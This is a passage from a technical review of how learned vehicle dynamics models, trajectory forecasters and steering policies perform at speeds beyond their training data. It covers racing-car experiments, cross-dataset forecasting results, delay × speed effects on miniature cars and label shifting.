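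Three runs per model is a small sample. If the two models were equally good and three of the six runs succeeded, all three successes would be the network's by chance one time in twenty. The mean speed of 3.47 m/s is also only slightly above the training limit, and no run reached the 5–7 m/s group. Faster computation may have contributed to the network's success. In a separate timing test, the optimised network evaluated 2,048 command sequences in 0.035 seconds, while the bicycle model took about 0.07 seconds, and a controller that replans sooner can correct errors sooner. The runs are good evidence that the augmented network was usable on a real vehicle just above its training speeds. The plain network was not tested in these runs.

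### Racing cars and networks with physics inside

Maheshwari and colleagues used physics to create training examples. Another approach builds the equations of motion into the network, which then learns only the uncertain parts, such as the tyre forces. Racing is a natural test of this approach because race cars drive close to the limit of their grip.

Wegrzynowski, Czechmanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Learning dynamics models for velocity estimation in autonomous racing*, compared several model designs on a 4.5 kg remote-controlled car. The models had to estimate the car's current velocity from its acceleration sensors, motor and steering, rather than predict its trajectory. The team trained them on drives using one set of tyres with a friction coefficient of about 0.65, then tested them on the same tyres and on a taped set with a coefficient of about 0.43.

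| Model | Error on the known tyres | Error on the unseen tyres |
|---|---|---|
| Physics equations with a fitted tyre formula | 0.0654 | 0.489 |
| Fully neural | 0.0058 | 0.0781 |
| Physics equations, neural tyre forces and a friction estimate | 0.0063 | 0.0237 |

The errors are weighted mean squared errors, so only their ratios matter here. The fully neural model was the most accurate on the known tyres, but its error rose thirteenfold on the unseen ones. The combined model was slightly less accurate on the known tyres, but its error rose less than fourfold. It multiplies its learned tyre forces by a friction coefficient that it re-estimates during the drive, so it can adapt when grip changes.

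Including physics in the network did not guarantee robustness. A version with neural tyre forces but no friction estimate was about as accurate as the others on known tyres but became unstable on unseen ones. The purely physical model had the largest errors on both sets. The advantage seems to come from including friction, the quantity that changes, rather than from including physics in general.

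This experiment did not change the speed, but lower grip, like higher speed, brings a car closer to its cornering limit. In a bend with a 200 m radius, the maximum speed is 35.7 m/s at a friction coefficient of 0.65 and 29.0 m/s at 0.43. Lowering the grip is still a different test from raising the speed, because higher speed also changes drag, other aerodynamic forces and the time available to react.

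Piccinini and colleagues did include an increase in speed. Their network calculates the steering angle that a full-size race car needs to follow a planned trajectory, in a racing series with speeds of up to 260 km/h. It contains the kinematic term L/R explicitly and learns the slip correction. Their measurements showed that this correction depends on speed even at the same lateral acceleration, which they attribute to aerodynamics and the car's handling. They therefore made some of the coefficients polynomial functions of speed.

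The training data came from one lap and the validation data from the next, for which the team had raised the reference speed. Trained on all three track sectors, the physics-structured network had a typical steering error of 0.103° on the second lap, compared with 0.217° for a general-purpose network with nearly as many parameters. When both were trained on only one sector, the structured network's error was 0.097° and the general-purpose network's was 0.327°. The structured network was therefore more accurate with one sector of training data than the general-purpose network was with all three.

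As a test of higher speed, this result is weaker than it looks. The car had different tyres on the second lap, so the effect of speed cannot be separated from that of the tyres. Piccinini and colleagues also used the second lap to choose the network's settings and to decide when to stop training, so it was not an independent test. The network's structure keeps the kinematic term correct at any speed, but one of the fitted coefficients is a cubic polynomial in speed, which can be badly wrong outside the range to which it was fitted.

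Arrafi and colleagues trained their model on three laps of a road course in Indiana with a full-size autonomous Indy car and tested it on two laps of a different track, the Las Vegas Motor Speedway. The model adjusts the parameters of a physics model within fixed bounds and then adds a small learned correction. Its typical error in predicting sideways velocity one time step ahead was 0.019 m/s, compared with 0.124 m/s for the physics model alone and 0.123 m/s for a network without physics.

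The advantage nearly vanished when the models had to predict further ahead. Over 0.6 seconds, the combined model had an average position error of 0.151 m, against 0.155 m and 0.143 m for two earlier models that also combine physics with learning. Relative to the first of these, it cut one-step sideways velocity error by 74% but average position error by only 3%. A controller plans over many steps, so the longer prediction is more relevant. The tracks differ in layout as well as in how fast a car can drive them, and Arrafi and colleagues do not report results by speed.

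Ali, Arrafi and colleagues (2026), in *CAPE*, compared three learned physics-based models in a closed-loop racing simulation with five controllers. With one of these, an adaptive controller that plans ahead, average lap times were 5.82, 8.80 and 12.99 seconds depending on the model. These lap times don't show which model would best predict a real car's motion, because the simulated car moved according to whichever model was being tested. A model that overestimated tyre grip would give the simulated car too much grip and could produce a faster lap.

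### Why errors in metres grow with speed

Displacement error, the usual score for traffic forecasters, makes fast traffic look harder than slow traffic even when the forecaster is equally skilful. Suppose a forecaster underestimates a vehicle's speed by 5%. After 3 seconds the forecast is behind the vehicle by

0.05 × speed × 3 s,

which is 1.5 m at 10 m/s and 4.5 m at 30 m/s. The relative error is 5% in both cases.

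Not every mistake grows this way:

| Mistake in the forecast | Error after 3 s at 10 m/s | Error after 3 s at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Speed wrong by 5% | 1.5 m | 4.5 m |
| Direction wrong by 2° | 1.0 m | 3.1 m |
| Speed wrong by 0.5 m/s | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Braking of 0.5 m/s² not foreseen | 2.25 m | 2.25 m |

Dividing every error by the distance travelled would therefore overcorrect for speed. A missed braking manoeuvre would look only a third as serious at 30 m/s as at 10 m/s, although the error in metres is the same.

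Fixed thresholds have a similar effect. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari et al., 2024) counts a forecast as a miss if its final position is more than 2 m from the true one. Under that rule, the 5% speed error is acceptable after 3 seconds at 10 m/s but a miss at 30 m/s.

It is better to compare a forecaster's error with that of a simple model on the same scenes. Navarro and colleagues used a naive model that sees neither the map nor the other road users. When they withheld scenes with many bystanders from training, the final error of Wayformer, a widely used forecaster, was 21% higher on those scenes than on familiar ones. The naive model's error also rose, by 12%, so part of the increase came from the scenes being harder to predict. The naive model's error was 4.7 times Wayformer's on familiar scenes and 4.3 times on the withheld ones, so Wayformer's relative advantage fell by about 7%. The same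 comparison would suit a test on faster traffic, where some of the increase in error, measured in metres, is certain to come from vehicles travelling farther.

### Fast vehicles hidden in the average

The average prediction error over all vehicles may not reflect the error for fast ones. In *Risk-aware Trajectory Prediction by Incorporating Spatio-temporal Traffic Interaction Analysis*, Thuremella, Ince and Kunze (2024) used an established forecaster, Trajectron++, and nuScenes, a dataset of 5.5 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore. They reported errors separately for vehicles whose speed had exceeded 14 m/s, the higher of the two cities' speed limits.

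They aimed to improve forecasts where vehicles and pedestrians often come close to each other. They divided each neighbourhood into a grid, counted the close encounters in each cell, and made training examples from the riskiest cells count up to ten times as much. In another version, they ignored stationary vehicles during training. The table gives the average error of the most likely forecast after 3 seconds.

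| Training method | All vehicles | Stationary | Moving | Above 14 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.14 m | 0.07 m | 1.83 m | 2.57 m |
| More weight on risky places | 1.08 m | 0.06 m | 1.74 m | 2.58 m |
| No weight on stationary vehicles | 1.10 m | 0.08 m | 1.76 m | 2.48 m |
| Both changes | 1.09 m | 0.08 m | 1.73 m | 2.50 m |

Giving extra weight to risky places reduced the overall error by 5%. For fast vehicles, the error was 2 cm higher after 2 seconds, 1 cm higher after 3 seconds and 4 cm lower after 4 seconds. The increases are too small to show real harm, but they show that the average error can fall without predictions improving for fast vehicles. Thuremella and colleagues would not have noticed this if they had not reported fast vehicles in a separate column.

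Ignoring stationary vehicles improved predictions for fast vehicles more, reducing their error after 4 seconds from 4.51 m to 4.23 m. The benefit was greatest above 20 m/s, but Thuremella and colleagues warn that they had very few vehicles that fast and that these results may vary between training runs.

Parked cars also distort comparisons between datasets. The original forecaster's averages imply that about 39% of the test vehicles were stationary. If that share rose to 60%, the same forecaster's overall error after 3 seconds would fall from 1.14 m to about 0.77 m. A dataset of city streets can easily contain more parked cars than one of motorways, and this alone can make its average error lower.

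The training data in this study included some fast vehicles, though they were rare. The results therefore concern how a forecaster balances accuracy across the speeds in its training data, and provide little evidence about speeds beyond that range.

### Low errors on highways

Fast traffic can be easy to forecast if it moves in nearly straight lines. In *Predicting Vehicles Trajectories in Urban Scenarios with Transformer Networks and Augmented Information*, Quintanar, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues (2021) tested a simple forecaster on drone recordings from several kinds of road. It received 3.2 seconds of a vehicle's past positions and predicted the next 4.8 seconds, without a map or information about other vehicles.

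The forecaster's average final error was 2.96 m on highD, a dataset of German motorway traffic. The error was about 17 m on roundabouts not seen in training and ranged from 3.9 m to 17.2 m on unseen junctions. Quintanar and colleagues attribute the low error on highD to the strongly linear motion in that dataset.

The contrast is even greater relative to the distance travelled. A car at 30 m/s covers 144 m in 4.8 seconds, so an error of 2.96 m would be about 2% of its path. A car going around a roundabout at 8 m/s covers 38 m in the same time, so an error of 17 m would be about 44%. But part of the contrast comes from how the data were split. Quintanar and colleagues held out whole roundabouts and junctions for testing but describe no held-out locations for the highway data. When the roundabout recordings in training and test came from the same locations, the error fell from about 17 m to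 4.9 m.

The highway forecaster was trained and tested on motorway traffic, so it had already seen high speeds in training, and these figures are not evidence that it is robust to speed. When Quintanar and colleagues tested it on merging traffic from another dataset, its final error rose from 2.96 m to 5.14 m. Merging vehicles must change lanes and adjust to each other, and the recording sites were also different.

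*SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) reports a larger decline in performance between highway datasets. Models trained on highD to predict the motion of a platoon, a line of vehicles following one another, were tested without adjustment on two American freeways in the older NGSIM dataset. The model with the lowest speed error on highD had average errors of 3.3 and 3.7 m/s on those freeways, while a model with physical constraints had errors of about 1.3 m/s on both. Between 88% and 97% of the other learned models' platoon predictions counted as unstable, compared with about 4% for the constrained model.

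A tester who chose a model by its highD score would have picked one that did badly on NGSIM. Speeds probably fell from highD to NGSIM, the opposite of what a higher-speed test requires, because highD covers fast motorways and NGSIM covers rush-hour traffic. The result supports using physical constraints when traffic conditions change in general, but an increase in speed would need its own test.

### Tests across datasets

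The largest published declines in forecasting come from training on one dataset and testing on another. Feng and colleagues converted three datasets to a common format: nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They trained forecasters on each and tested them on all three, with 2 seconds of history and 6 seconds to predict. The score is the final error in metres of the best of six forecasts, plus a penalty of up to 1 if the forecaster had given that forecast a low probability. These are the results for MTR, a forecaster with 60 million parameters:

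| Training data | Test on nuScenes | Test on Argoverse 2 | Test on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

On Waymo scenes, a forecaster trained on Waymo scores 2.13, while one trained on nuScenes scores 7.38. The worse score must come mostly from the training data, since the Waymo scenes are not especially hard for a model trained on Waymo.

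One possible cause is the amount of training data, as nuScenes supplied 32,000 trajectories and Waymo 1.8 million. Feng and colleagues checked this by training AutoBot, a smaller forecaster, on 30,000 trajectories from each dataset. When tested on Waymo, the version trained on nuScenes trailed the version trained on Waymo by 4.42 with the full datasets and by 3.66 with equal amounts. Quantity explained about a sixth of the gap for this forecaster. They attribute much of the rest to variety, because Waymo has about twice the share of left and right turns and a smaller share of trajectories that a simple filter can predict by continuing the recent motion.

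They sorted their results by trajectory shape and by how badly the simple filter did, but not by vehicle speed, so they did not isolate the effect of speed. They also note that their "straight" category includes both accelerating and braking vehicles. Faster traffic in a dataset could have contributed to the declines, as could differences in maps, labelling, road layouts and local driving habits.

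Even a single dataset contains several of these differences. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 10,000 examples from one city at a time, all from the same dataset. The model trained on Pittsburgh data scored 2.4 in Pittsburgh, 2.7 in Boston and 3.5 in Singapore. Singapore drives on the left, which could account for much of its score even if speeds were the same.

In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) removed more of the differences between datasets before testing. They trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo, after giving both datasets the same history length, one target vehicle per scene and the same types of map information. Because Waymo's recordings are shorter, they scored only the first 4.1 seconds of each forecast. They measured robustness by the increase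 in displacement error from Argoverse 2 to Waymo.

Yao and colleagues' forecaster represents past tracks, lanes and future paths as polynomials instead of long lists of points. In the standard Argoverse 2 competition test, the final error of its most likely forecast was 3.4% higher than that of a leading model with about twenty times as many parameters. With six forecasts allowed, the final error was 19% higher. On Waymo data, Yao and colleagues report that their forecaster was significantly more robust than the larger models.

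Representing trajectories as polynomials should help at higher speeds, because a faster vehicle doesn't need a more complicated curve. Motion at constant speed is a polynomial of degree one however fast the vehicle goes, and constant acceleration adds only one degree. The representation also rules out implausible shapes, but the network can still predict the wrong distance, because the coefficients for a fast vehicle can be larger than any in its training data.

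The protocol doesn't directly test prediction at higher speeds, because Yao and colleagues controlled a variable other than speed. An increase in error, measured in metres, would combine the effects of poor generalisation and any difference in how far the vehicles travel. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also notes that Waymo deliberately favours target vehicles that depart from constant speed or a straight line, and finds that its map geometry differs clearly from that of Argoverse 2. Errors could therefore rise on Waymo even if vehicles in both datasets moved at the same speeds. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (2025) also studies forecasting robustness across datasets.

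Physical knowledge has also helped in this kind of test. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its model, which learns vehicle dynamics and features that stay the same across datasets, transfers better to unseen datasets than earlier forecasters. It also finds that Wayformer and MTR transfer reasonably well with enough training data, which fits the advantage Feng and colleagues found for training on Waymo.

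Simulated traffic has helped forecasting models less than synthetic high-speed driving data helped the off-road vehicle. Feng and colleagues generated 30,000 scenes with a driving simulator and trained AutoBot on them. It scored 14.35 on nuScenes (lower is better), compared with 3.55 after training on real nuScenes data and 3.56 after training on both. They attribute the poor result to the simplicity and limited variety of the simulated scenes. A bicycle model can approximate the physics of one fast vehicle, but a simulator of fast traffic also has to reproduce how drivers respond to one another at those speeds.

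## Steering policies driven at a speed they were not trained on

The most direct test of steering policies at unfamiliar speeds used miniature cars on an indoor track. In *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance...*, Tampuu, Roosild and Uduste (2024) trained policies on slow and fast driving and ran each at both speeds. Some of the same researchers had earlier tested steering policies in a full-size car at 0.5 to 0.8 times the speed of the human driver the policies learned from. They chose the lower speeds as a precaution, but later argued that driving too slowly can itself make a good policy fail.

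### Delay times speed

A car keeps moving between the moment its camera takes an image and the moment its wheels respond. The distance it covers in that time is

delay × speed.

During a total delay of 100 ms, a car travels 1 m at 10 m/s and 3 m at 30 m/s. To start turning at the same point, the slow car needs the command 1 m before that point and the fast car needs it 3 m before. Over the 2 m in between, the camera shows nearly the same road at both speeds, but only the fast car must already have the command to turn. The length of this stretch is the delay times the difference in speed, so a delay of 200 ms would double it to 4 m.

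A policy that learned at 10 m/s and drives at 30 m/s would therefore start its turns 2 m too late. With the two speeds swapped, it would start them 2 m too early.

A policy trained on slow driving would still steer too late and too little at higher speeds if it ran on a faster computer. Human drivers steer early to allow for their own reaction time and the car's slow response, so recordings of fast driving contain earlier commands than recordings of slow driving. Fast turns also need more steering because the tyres slip more.

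### The miniature-car experiment

Tampuu and colleagues used a Donkey Car, a 1:10 scale model with a wide-angle camera and a small on-board computer. Their track was 17 m long and 60–80 cm wide, with five left and two right turns. The slow laps averaged 24.25 s (0.7 m/s), the lowest speed the motor allowed. The fast laps took 14.85 s (1.1 m/s), near the limit of what a person could drive comfortably. The car could not measure its own speed, so the operator kept adjusting the throttle to hold lap times steady as the battery drained.

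A human driver using a gamepad tends to steer jerkily at high speed, which would have made the fast recordings different for reasons unrelated to the task. The team therefore trained a "teacher" network on a variety of speeds and had it drive the laps for both datasets, about 20,000 images each. They then trained two kinds of steering network on these recordings, one that receives a single image and one that receives the last three. Three consecutive images show how quickly the view is changing, whereas a single image gives almost no information about speed.

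The open-loop error in the table is the average absolute difference between the network's steering command and the teacher's. For the closed-loop test, each network steered the car for ten laps at each speed while the team counted collisions with the walls.

| Network | Trained on | Error on slow data | Error on fast data | Collisions driving slowly | Collisions driving fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
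| One image | Slow laps | 0.0232 | 0.0473 | 0 | 10 |
| One image | Fast laps | 0.0266 | 0.0237 | 16 | 2 |
| Three images | Slow laps | 0.0888 | 0.1298 | 0 | 20 |
| Three images | Fast laps | 0.0614 | 0.0612 | 19 | 8 |

Every network crashed more at the speed it had not trained on. Even the fast-trained single-image network hit the wall twice at high speed, so fast laps were somewhat harder in themselves, but most of the slow-trained network's ten collisions came from its lack of fast training. The crashes also fit the pattern expected from delay × speed, the distance the car travels during the delay. Slow-trained networks turned too late at high speed and hit the outside wall, while fast-trained networks turned too early at low speed and hit the inside wall.

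Most of these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the fast-trained single-image network's 18 collisions had been equally likely to happen at either speed, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 2 would occur about once in 760 experiments. For the three-image network, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 8 would occur about once in 19 experiments, which is much weaker evidence. These calculations treat collisions as independent, and the team drove only one network of each type, so an unusual training run could have affected any single row.

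Tampuu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to task shift, meaning that the same image needs a different command at a different speed. But their teacher was itself a single-image network. It could not distinguish the two speeds except by slight motion blur in the turns, so it must have applied nearly the same rule from image to steering in both datasets. The recordings probably differed more in where the car was on the track. A fast car runs wider in a turn, and the teacher would have steered harder in response to the changed view. If so, part of the failure was an input shift, because each network reached positions that its training images did not cover. The experiment is strong evidence that these policies do not carry over between speeds, but weaker evidence that contradictory steering labels are the reason.

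### Errors that the open-loop test missed

When the fast-trained single-image network was switched from fast to slow driving, its open-loop error rose only from 0.0237 to 0.0266, but its collisions rose from 2 to 16. The fast-trained three-image network's error barely changed, but its collisions more than doubled. Testing on recordings alone would have suggested that both networks could drive slowly.

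On the slow data, ranking the networks by error did not match ranking them by collisions. The three-image network trained on slow laps had the largest error of the four, 0.0888, but never crashed. The rankings matched better on the fast data, where the network with the smallest error had the fewest collisions and the one with the largest error had the most.

Average error over all images can be a poor guide to driving, partly because it gives little weight to the few images that matter. If a policy starts each of the seven turns 10 cm too early but is otherwise perfect, its commands are wrong for only 0.7 m of a 17 m lap, or 4% of the distance, yet on a track 60–80 cm wide those errors can put the car into the wall. The usual training loss also barely penalises small errors in the same direction, although these add up as the car drives. Tampuu and colleagues also found that all their networks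 steered slightly less than the teacher. Because slow driving needs gentler steering, this bias happened to reduce the fast-trained networks' error on slow data.

Engineers usually drive slowly when they first test a new policy on a real car. This limits the damage in a crash, but the low-speed collisions show that it does not necessarily make a crash less likely. A team that sees its fast-trained policy cut corners at walking pace could reject a policy that drives well at its normal speed. A team could also wrongly accept a policy after a good slow test, since the two slow-trained networks drove ten perfect slow laps and then crashed 10 and 20 times at the higher speed.

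### Detecting an unfamiliar speed

The three-image networks had an additional difficulty because consecutive images differ more when the car moves faster. The mean squared pixel difference between consecutive images was 22.4 in the slow recordings and 38.2 in the fast ones. Tampuu and colleagues wanted to know whether this change was visible inside the networks.

The researchers recorded the 256 activations of the network's second-to-last layer for every training sample. For each new sample, they then measured the average Euclidean distance from its activations to the five nearest sets of training activations. In the slow-trained networks, this distance averaged 0.81 for unseen slow samples and 1.82 for fast ones. In the fast-trained networks, it averaged 0.81 for unseen fast samples and 1.21 for slow ones.

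The AUROC measures how well this distance separates the two speeds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sample at the new speed lies farther from the training data than a randomly chosen sample at the familiar speed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The scores ranged from 0.718 to 0.932, depending on the network, the distance measure and the exact point where the activations were read.

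The team recorded the slow and fast laps separately, so lighting and motion blur could have contributed to these scores. As a control, they made artificial fast samples by skipping every other image in the slow recordings, which kept the individual images the same and increased only the change between them. The activations still moved farther from the training data on average in every comparison, with p-values below 10⁻²⁰, so the larger change between images has an effect of its own. However, skipping images doubles the apparent speed to 1.4 m/s, whereas the real fast laps reached only 1.1 m/s, so the control does not show how much of the original difference came from lighting or blur.

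One weakness of the method as a warning system is that distance from the training data predicts output error poorly. The three-image networks trained on fast data had clearly unusual activations on slow data, but their open-loop error was almost the same as on fast data.

The second, more serious weakness is that the team applied the analysis only to the three-image networks. Single images look nearly the same at both speeds, so this kind of monitor would probably detect little in a single-image network, even though the fast-trained one crashed 16 times when driven slowly. A detector that checks only whether inputs look familiar cannot flag a familiar input that requires a different command at the new speed. In a full-size car, comparing the speedometer reading with the range of training speeds would be simpler and work for both kinds of network.

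### Correcting for delay by shifting the labels

The distance a car travels during a delay is the delay multiplied by the car's speed, so a policy can fail even at its training speed if its computer is slow. In a separate experiment, Tampuu and colleagues tested a remedy they call *label shifting*. Training normally pairs each image with the steering command recorded at the same moment. The researchers instead paired each image with the command recorded a little later, so the network learns to output the command that will be correct when its computation finishes.

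The training data came from a skilled human driver who averaged 8.32 s per lap, or about 2 m/s. The on-board computer took 24 ms per image, and the team added artificial delays of up to 100 ms. For each combination of shift and delay, they raised the speed until the car crashed regularly, then slowed it slightly and attempted about 25 laps. The table gives the average lap time in seconds at this highest safe speed.

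| Computing time | No shift | 50 ms shift | 100 ms shift | 150 ms shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ms | 8.5 | 7.4 | no clean lap | no clean lap |
| 49 ms | 8.6 | 7.8 | 8.0 | no clean lap |
| 74 ms | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.5 | no clean lap |
| 99 ms | 11.5 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| 124 ms | 12.5 | 11.3 | 10.6 | 9.1 |

A lap time of up to 9.14 s counted as driving at the training speed. Without shifted labels, the policy met this limit with computing times of 24 and 49 ms but not with 74 ms. With labels shifted 150 ms into the future, it still met the limit at 124 ms. A 200 ms shift produced no clean laps at any tested delay, and shifting the labels into the past made every result worse.

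Shifting the labels too far makes the car turn early. With a 100 ms shift and only 24 ms of computing time, the command arrived 76 ms ahead of the human's, and the car could not complete a clean lap at any speed. Slowing down probably did not help because the labels came from fast driving and were already too early for a slow car.

The fastest policy in the table, with a 50 ms shift and no added wait, averaged 7.4 s per lap, faster than the fastest laps in its training data. Its commands came about 26 ms earlier than the human's, and higher speeds require earlier commands. Tampuu and colleagues also suggest that the network may simply have repeated the human's actions more reliably than the human did.

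In principle, the same method could adapt slow recordings to fast driving. In the earlier example with a 100 ms delay, a driver at 10 m/s gives the command 1 m before the turning point, and a car at 30 m/s needs it 3 m before. The slow car passes the 3 m mark 200 ms before its driver gives the command, so shifting the labels 200 ms earlier would put the command in the right place for the fast car. The team did not test this use. It would correct the timing but would not add the extra steering that a faster turn requires.

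The delay experiment confounds delay with decision rate, because the computer handled one image at a time and a longer delay meant fewer decisions per second. At a delay of 124 ms, the car received about eight commands per second, compared with the recording rate of 20. The lower decision rate may therefore account for some of the lost speed, and label shifting cannot correct for it.

Both experiments used toy cars trained and driven on the same track under similar lighting, and the networks controlled only the steering. Tampuu and colleagues believe that the lessons apply to full-size cars. The distance a car travels during a delay is certainly delay × speed at any size, but the number of collisions depends on the width of the track, the grip of the tyres and the size of the speed change (a factor of 1.6 here).

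### Racing policies with higher speed commands

Later work with 1:10 scale race cars raised the speed much further and reported more success. How much of that success counts as extrapolation depends on the speeds the cars actually reached.

In *RoboRacer Arena*, Clement, Poks and Bartocci (2026) trained policies in simulation at a nominal speed of 1.5 m/s and then ran them on a physical car with speed commands of up to 6 m/s. The network only corrects the basic command from Pure Pursuit, a classical controller that steers towards a point ahead on a precomputed racing line. The team compared a policy trained in their own three-dimensional simulator with one trained in F1TENTH Gym, an older and simpler simulator.

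The policy from the new simulator completed ten laps in a row without crashing at each of the commanded speeds of 4, 5 and 6 m/s. The policy from the older simulator crashed after nine laps at 3 m/s, eight at 4 m/s and three at 5 m/s. The first policy's average distance from the racing line stayed at about 10 cm at commanded speeds from 3 to 6 m/s, while the second's rose from 14.6 cm at 3 m/s to 19.6 cm at 5 m/s.

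The successful policy completed ten laps at a commanded speed four times its training speed, but it drove much slower than commanded. It averaged only 1.55 m/s in corners, almost exactly its nominal training speed. Clement and colleagues report that it was 41% slower in corners than on straights, which puts its average on the straights at about 2.6 m/s, or about 1.8 times the nominal training speed. The policy therefore exceeded its training speed mostly on the straights, where steering is easiest.

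The policy that crashed took corners well above the nominal training speed, at 2.21 m/s on average. Its best lap was also faster, at 11.32 s against 12.16 s for the successful policy. The successful policy may therefore have been robust because it slowed down for corners, which leaves open how well it would steer if it had to take them faster. The comparison also cannot show which feature of the new simulator helped, because the two simulators differ in both vehicle physics and collision rules, and it includes only nine runs in total.

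*Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case of speeds outside the training range. It describes a small network trained by reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves by trial and error to collect more reward. The network receives 170 distance readings from the area in front of the car, but not the car's speed, and outputs throttle and steering. During training, a weak motor setting limited the simulated car to 1.89 m/s. The team then made the motor's response to the throttle six times stronger and ran the same network, without further training, for ten laps on each of three simulated tracks.

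| Simulated track | Top speed, training setting | Top speed, stronger motor | Average lap, training setting | Average lap, stronger motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training track | 1.89 m/s | 4.83 m/s | 52.3 s | 25.6 s |
| First unseen track | 1.88 m/s | 4.87 m/s | 33.5 s | 18.1 s |
| Second unseen track | 1.89 m/s | 4.57 m/s | 23.6 s | 15.4 s |

Even the average speeds, between 3.0 and 3.8 m/s, were well above the training maximum. The policy held full throttle all the way round at the training speed, but with the stronger motor it cut the throttle in corners, sometimes to zero. On the two unseen tracks, its lowest speed in corners was below its lowest speed with the weak motor.

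The network has no memory and receives no measurement of speed, so the changed throttle must come from different distance readings. The faster car presumably reaches new positions on the track, and the network responds to the distance readings there by slowing down. This is less reliable than braking in direct response to excessive speed, because the car must first reach an unusual position.

Several differences may explain the contrast with the miniature cars of Tampuu and colleagues. The racing policy could slow down, while the steering-only networks could not. It had also collided 15,747 times during 20 million training steps, so its training included many bad positions, whereas the imitation networks had learned from recordings with the collisions removed. The racing policy also had more room. Sivashangaran and colleagues report deviations in metres and as percentages of track width,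 which imply that the simulated tracks were about 2.5 m wide, at least three times the width of the Donkey Car track. Starting a turn 20 cm late would probably cause a crash on the Donkey Car track but would be a minor error on the simulated ones.

The physical tests provide less evidence about speed. On three small tracks, the policy's lap times were about 12% shorter than a human demonstrator's, but the car never exceeded 2 m/s, barely faster than in training. Only a separate test in a single right-angle corner used much higher speeds, with runs at a constant 1, 3 and 5 m/s. At 3 m/s the car took a slightly wider line. At 5 m/s it lost grip, missed the inside of the corner and drifted towards the outer edge before straightening up. No steering policy can exceed the tyres' grip, so the run at 5 m/s may show a physical limit as much as a weakness of the network. A reference model trained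 at 5 m/s would have helped to separate the two.

### Combining slow recordings with fast driving

The "low-speed-to-high-speed transfer" in Liu and Cao (2025), *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning*, tests whether a policy can race in a different environment, not whether it can drive faster than it did in training. The policy learns to race in one simulated environment, where a fast expert controller supplies the correct commands. It must then race in a second environment with the same track shape and car but very different scenery. From the second environment, it receives only images and vehicle states that a slow, cautious controller collected, with no expert commands.

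The policy has an encoder that compresses each image into 512 numbers and a final layer that combines these with the car's velocity to produce throttle and steering. During training, a second network, the discriminator, uses the compressed image and the car's state to predict which of two environments the image came from. The encoder is trained to make this prediction fail. If this succeeds completely, images of the same situation have the same encoding in both environments, and a policy that works in the first will work in the second.

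The training therefore included high-speed driving, but the policy had seen the second environment's scenery only in slow recordings, so the combination was new. Liu and Cao show successful fast laps in the second environment but give no success rate or error for this experiment.

The slow recordings from the second environment contain few or no fast states, so the discriminator has little basis for comparing the two environments at high speed. The transfer can still work because a single simulated image depends mainly on the car's position and hardly on its speed. This is useful for a developer who can race safely in simulation but can drive only slowly at the real site. It does not help if no fast training data exist anywhere. Liu and Cao also deliberately kept the dynamics identical, whereas a real car's dynamics at high speed would differ from the simulation's.

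### Giving the policy its speed

Training on several speeds is not enough for a policy that receives one image and no speed reading. In the 2 m stretch from the earlier example, half of the training labels might be "turn" and half "straight on". A policy trained with squared error would then output the average, a half-turn that suits neither speed.

A policy that receives several images could work out its speed from them, but it may never learn to. Tampuu and colleagues point out that if the expert always takes straights at one speed and bends at another, the scene already determines the speed, so the network gains nothing by estimating it from the images.

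Giving the policy its speed as a number removes this ambiguity, but only within the training range. It can also cause the *inertia problem*, in which a policy that controls its own speed learns to maintain its current speed, so a stopped car may fail to start again.

A speed input can stop working towards the top of its range, as a test of simulated drivers shows. In *Control-ITRA*, Lioutas, Ścibior and colleagues (2025) trained a model of human driving on more than 1,000 hours of drone recordings, mostly from intersections, with target speed as an optional input. They tested targets from 0 to 110 km/h in 20-second episodes at five locations it was not trained on. The table shows the results with other traffic present.

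| Target speed | Target reached | Collision rate without a target | Collision rate with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 72.6% | 23% | 23% |
| 35 km/h | 46.8% | 21% | 35% |
| 55 km/h | 21.8% | 22% | 40% |
| 70 km/h | 2.5% | 21% | 37% |
| 90 km/h | 0.6% | 22% | 40% |
| 110 km/h | 0.1% | 22% | 41% |

With target speeds of 70 km/h or more, the simulated car almost never reached its target, but its collision rate was nearly twice as high as with no target. Raising the target from 55 to 110 km/h had almost no further effect on collisions. Red-light violations also increased, with a 55 km/h target raising their rate from 22% to 45% when there was no other traffic. The high targets seem to have made the model drive more aggressively, but not at the requested speed.

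Lioutas and colleagues give four reasons for the low success rates: their training data contain few examples of high speed, the test roads have a single lane, the cars start at speeds that make high targets hard to reach, and 20 seconds may be too short. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these causes. The car almost never drove at 110 km/h when that was its target, so the collision rate for that target comes almost entirely from driving at other speeds.

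A policy can also output speed and steering together, so that it learns which steering belongs to which speed. The two no longer match if a tester limits the speed afterwards. If the policy chooses 15 m/s with matching steering, and a safety rule caps the car at 8 m/s, the car still steers for 15 m/s and turns too early. Tampuu and colleagues suggest a policy that assigns a probability to every combination of speed and steering, which would let the tester pick the most probable combination below the cap.

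Many newer systems output a path and leave the steering to a separate controller. In ordinary driving, the best path through a bend changes little with speed, and the controller handles delay and tyre slip, so task shift is smaller than in policies that steer directly. Input shift still affects policies that use several images. The car also moves while the computer is producing the path, covering 1.4 m in 50 ms at 100 km/h, and the controller has to account for that distance before it follows the path.

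## Highway tests of planners trained on city streets

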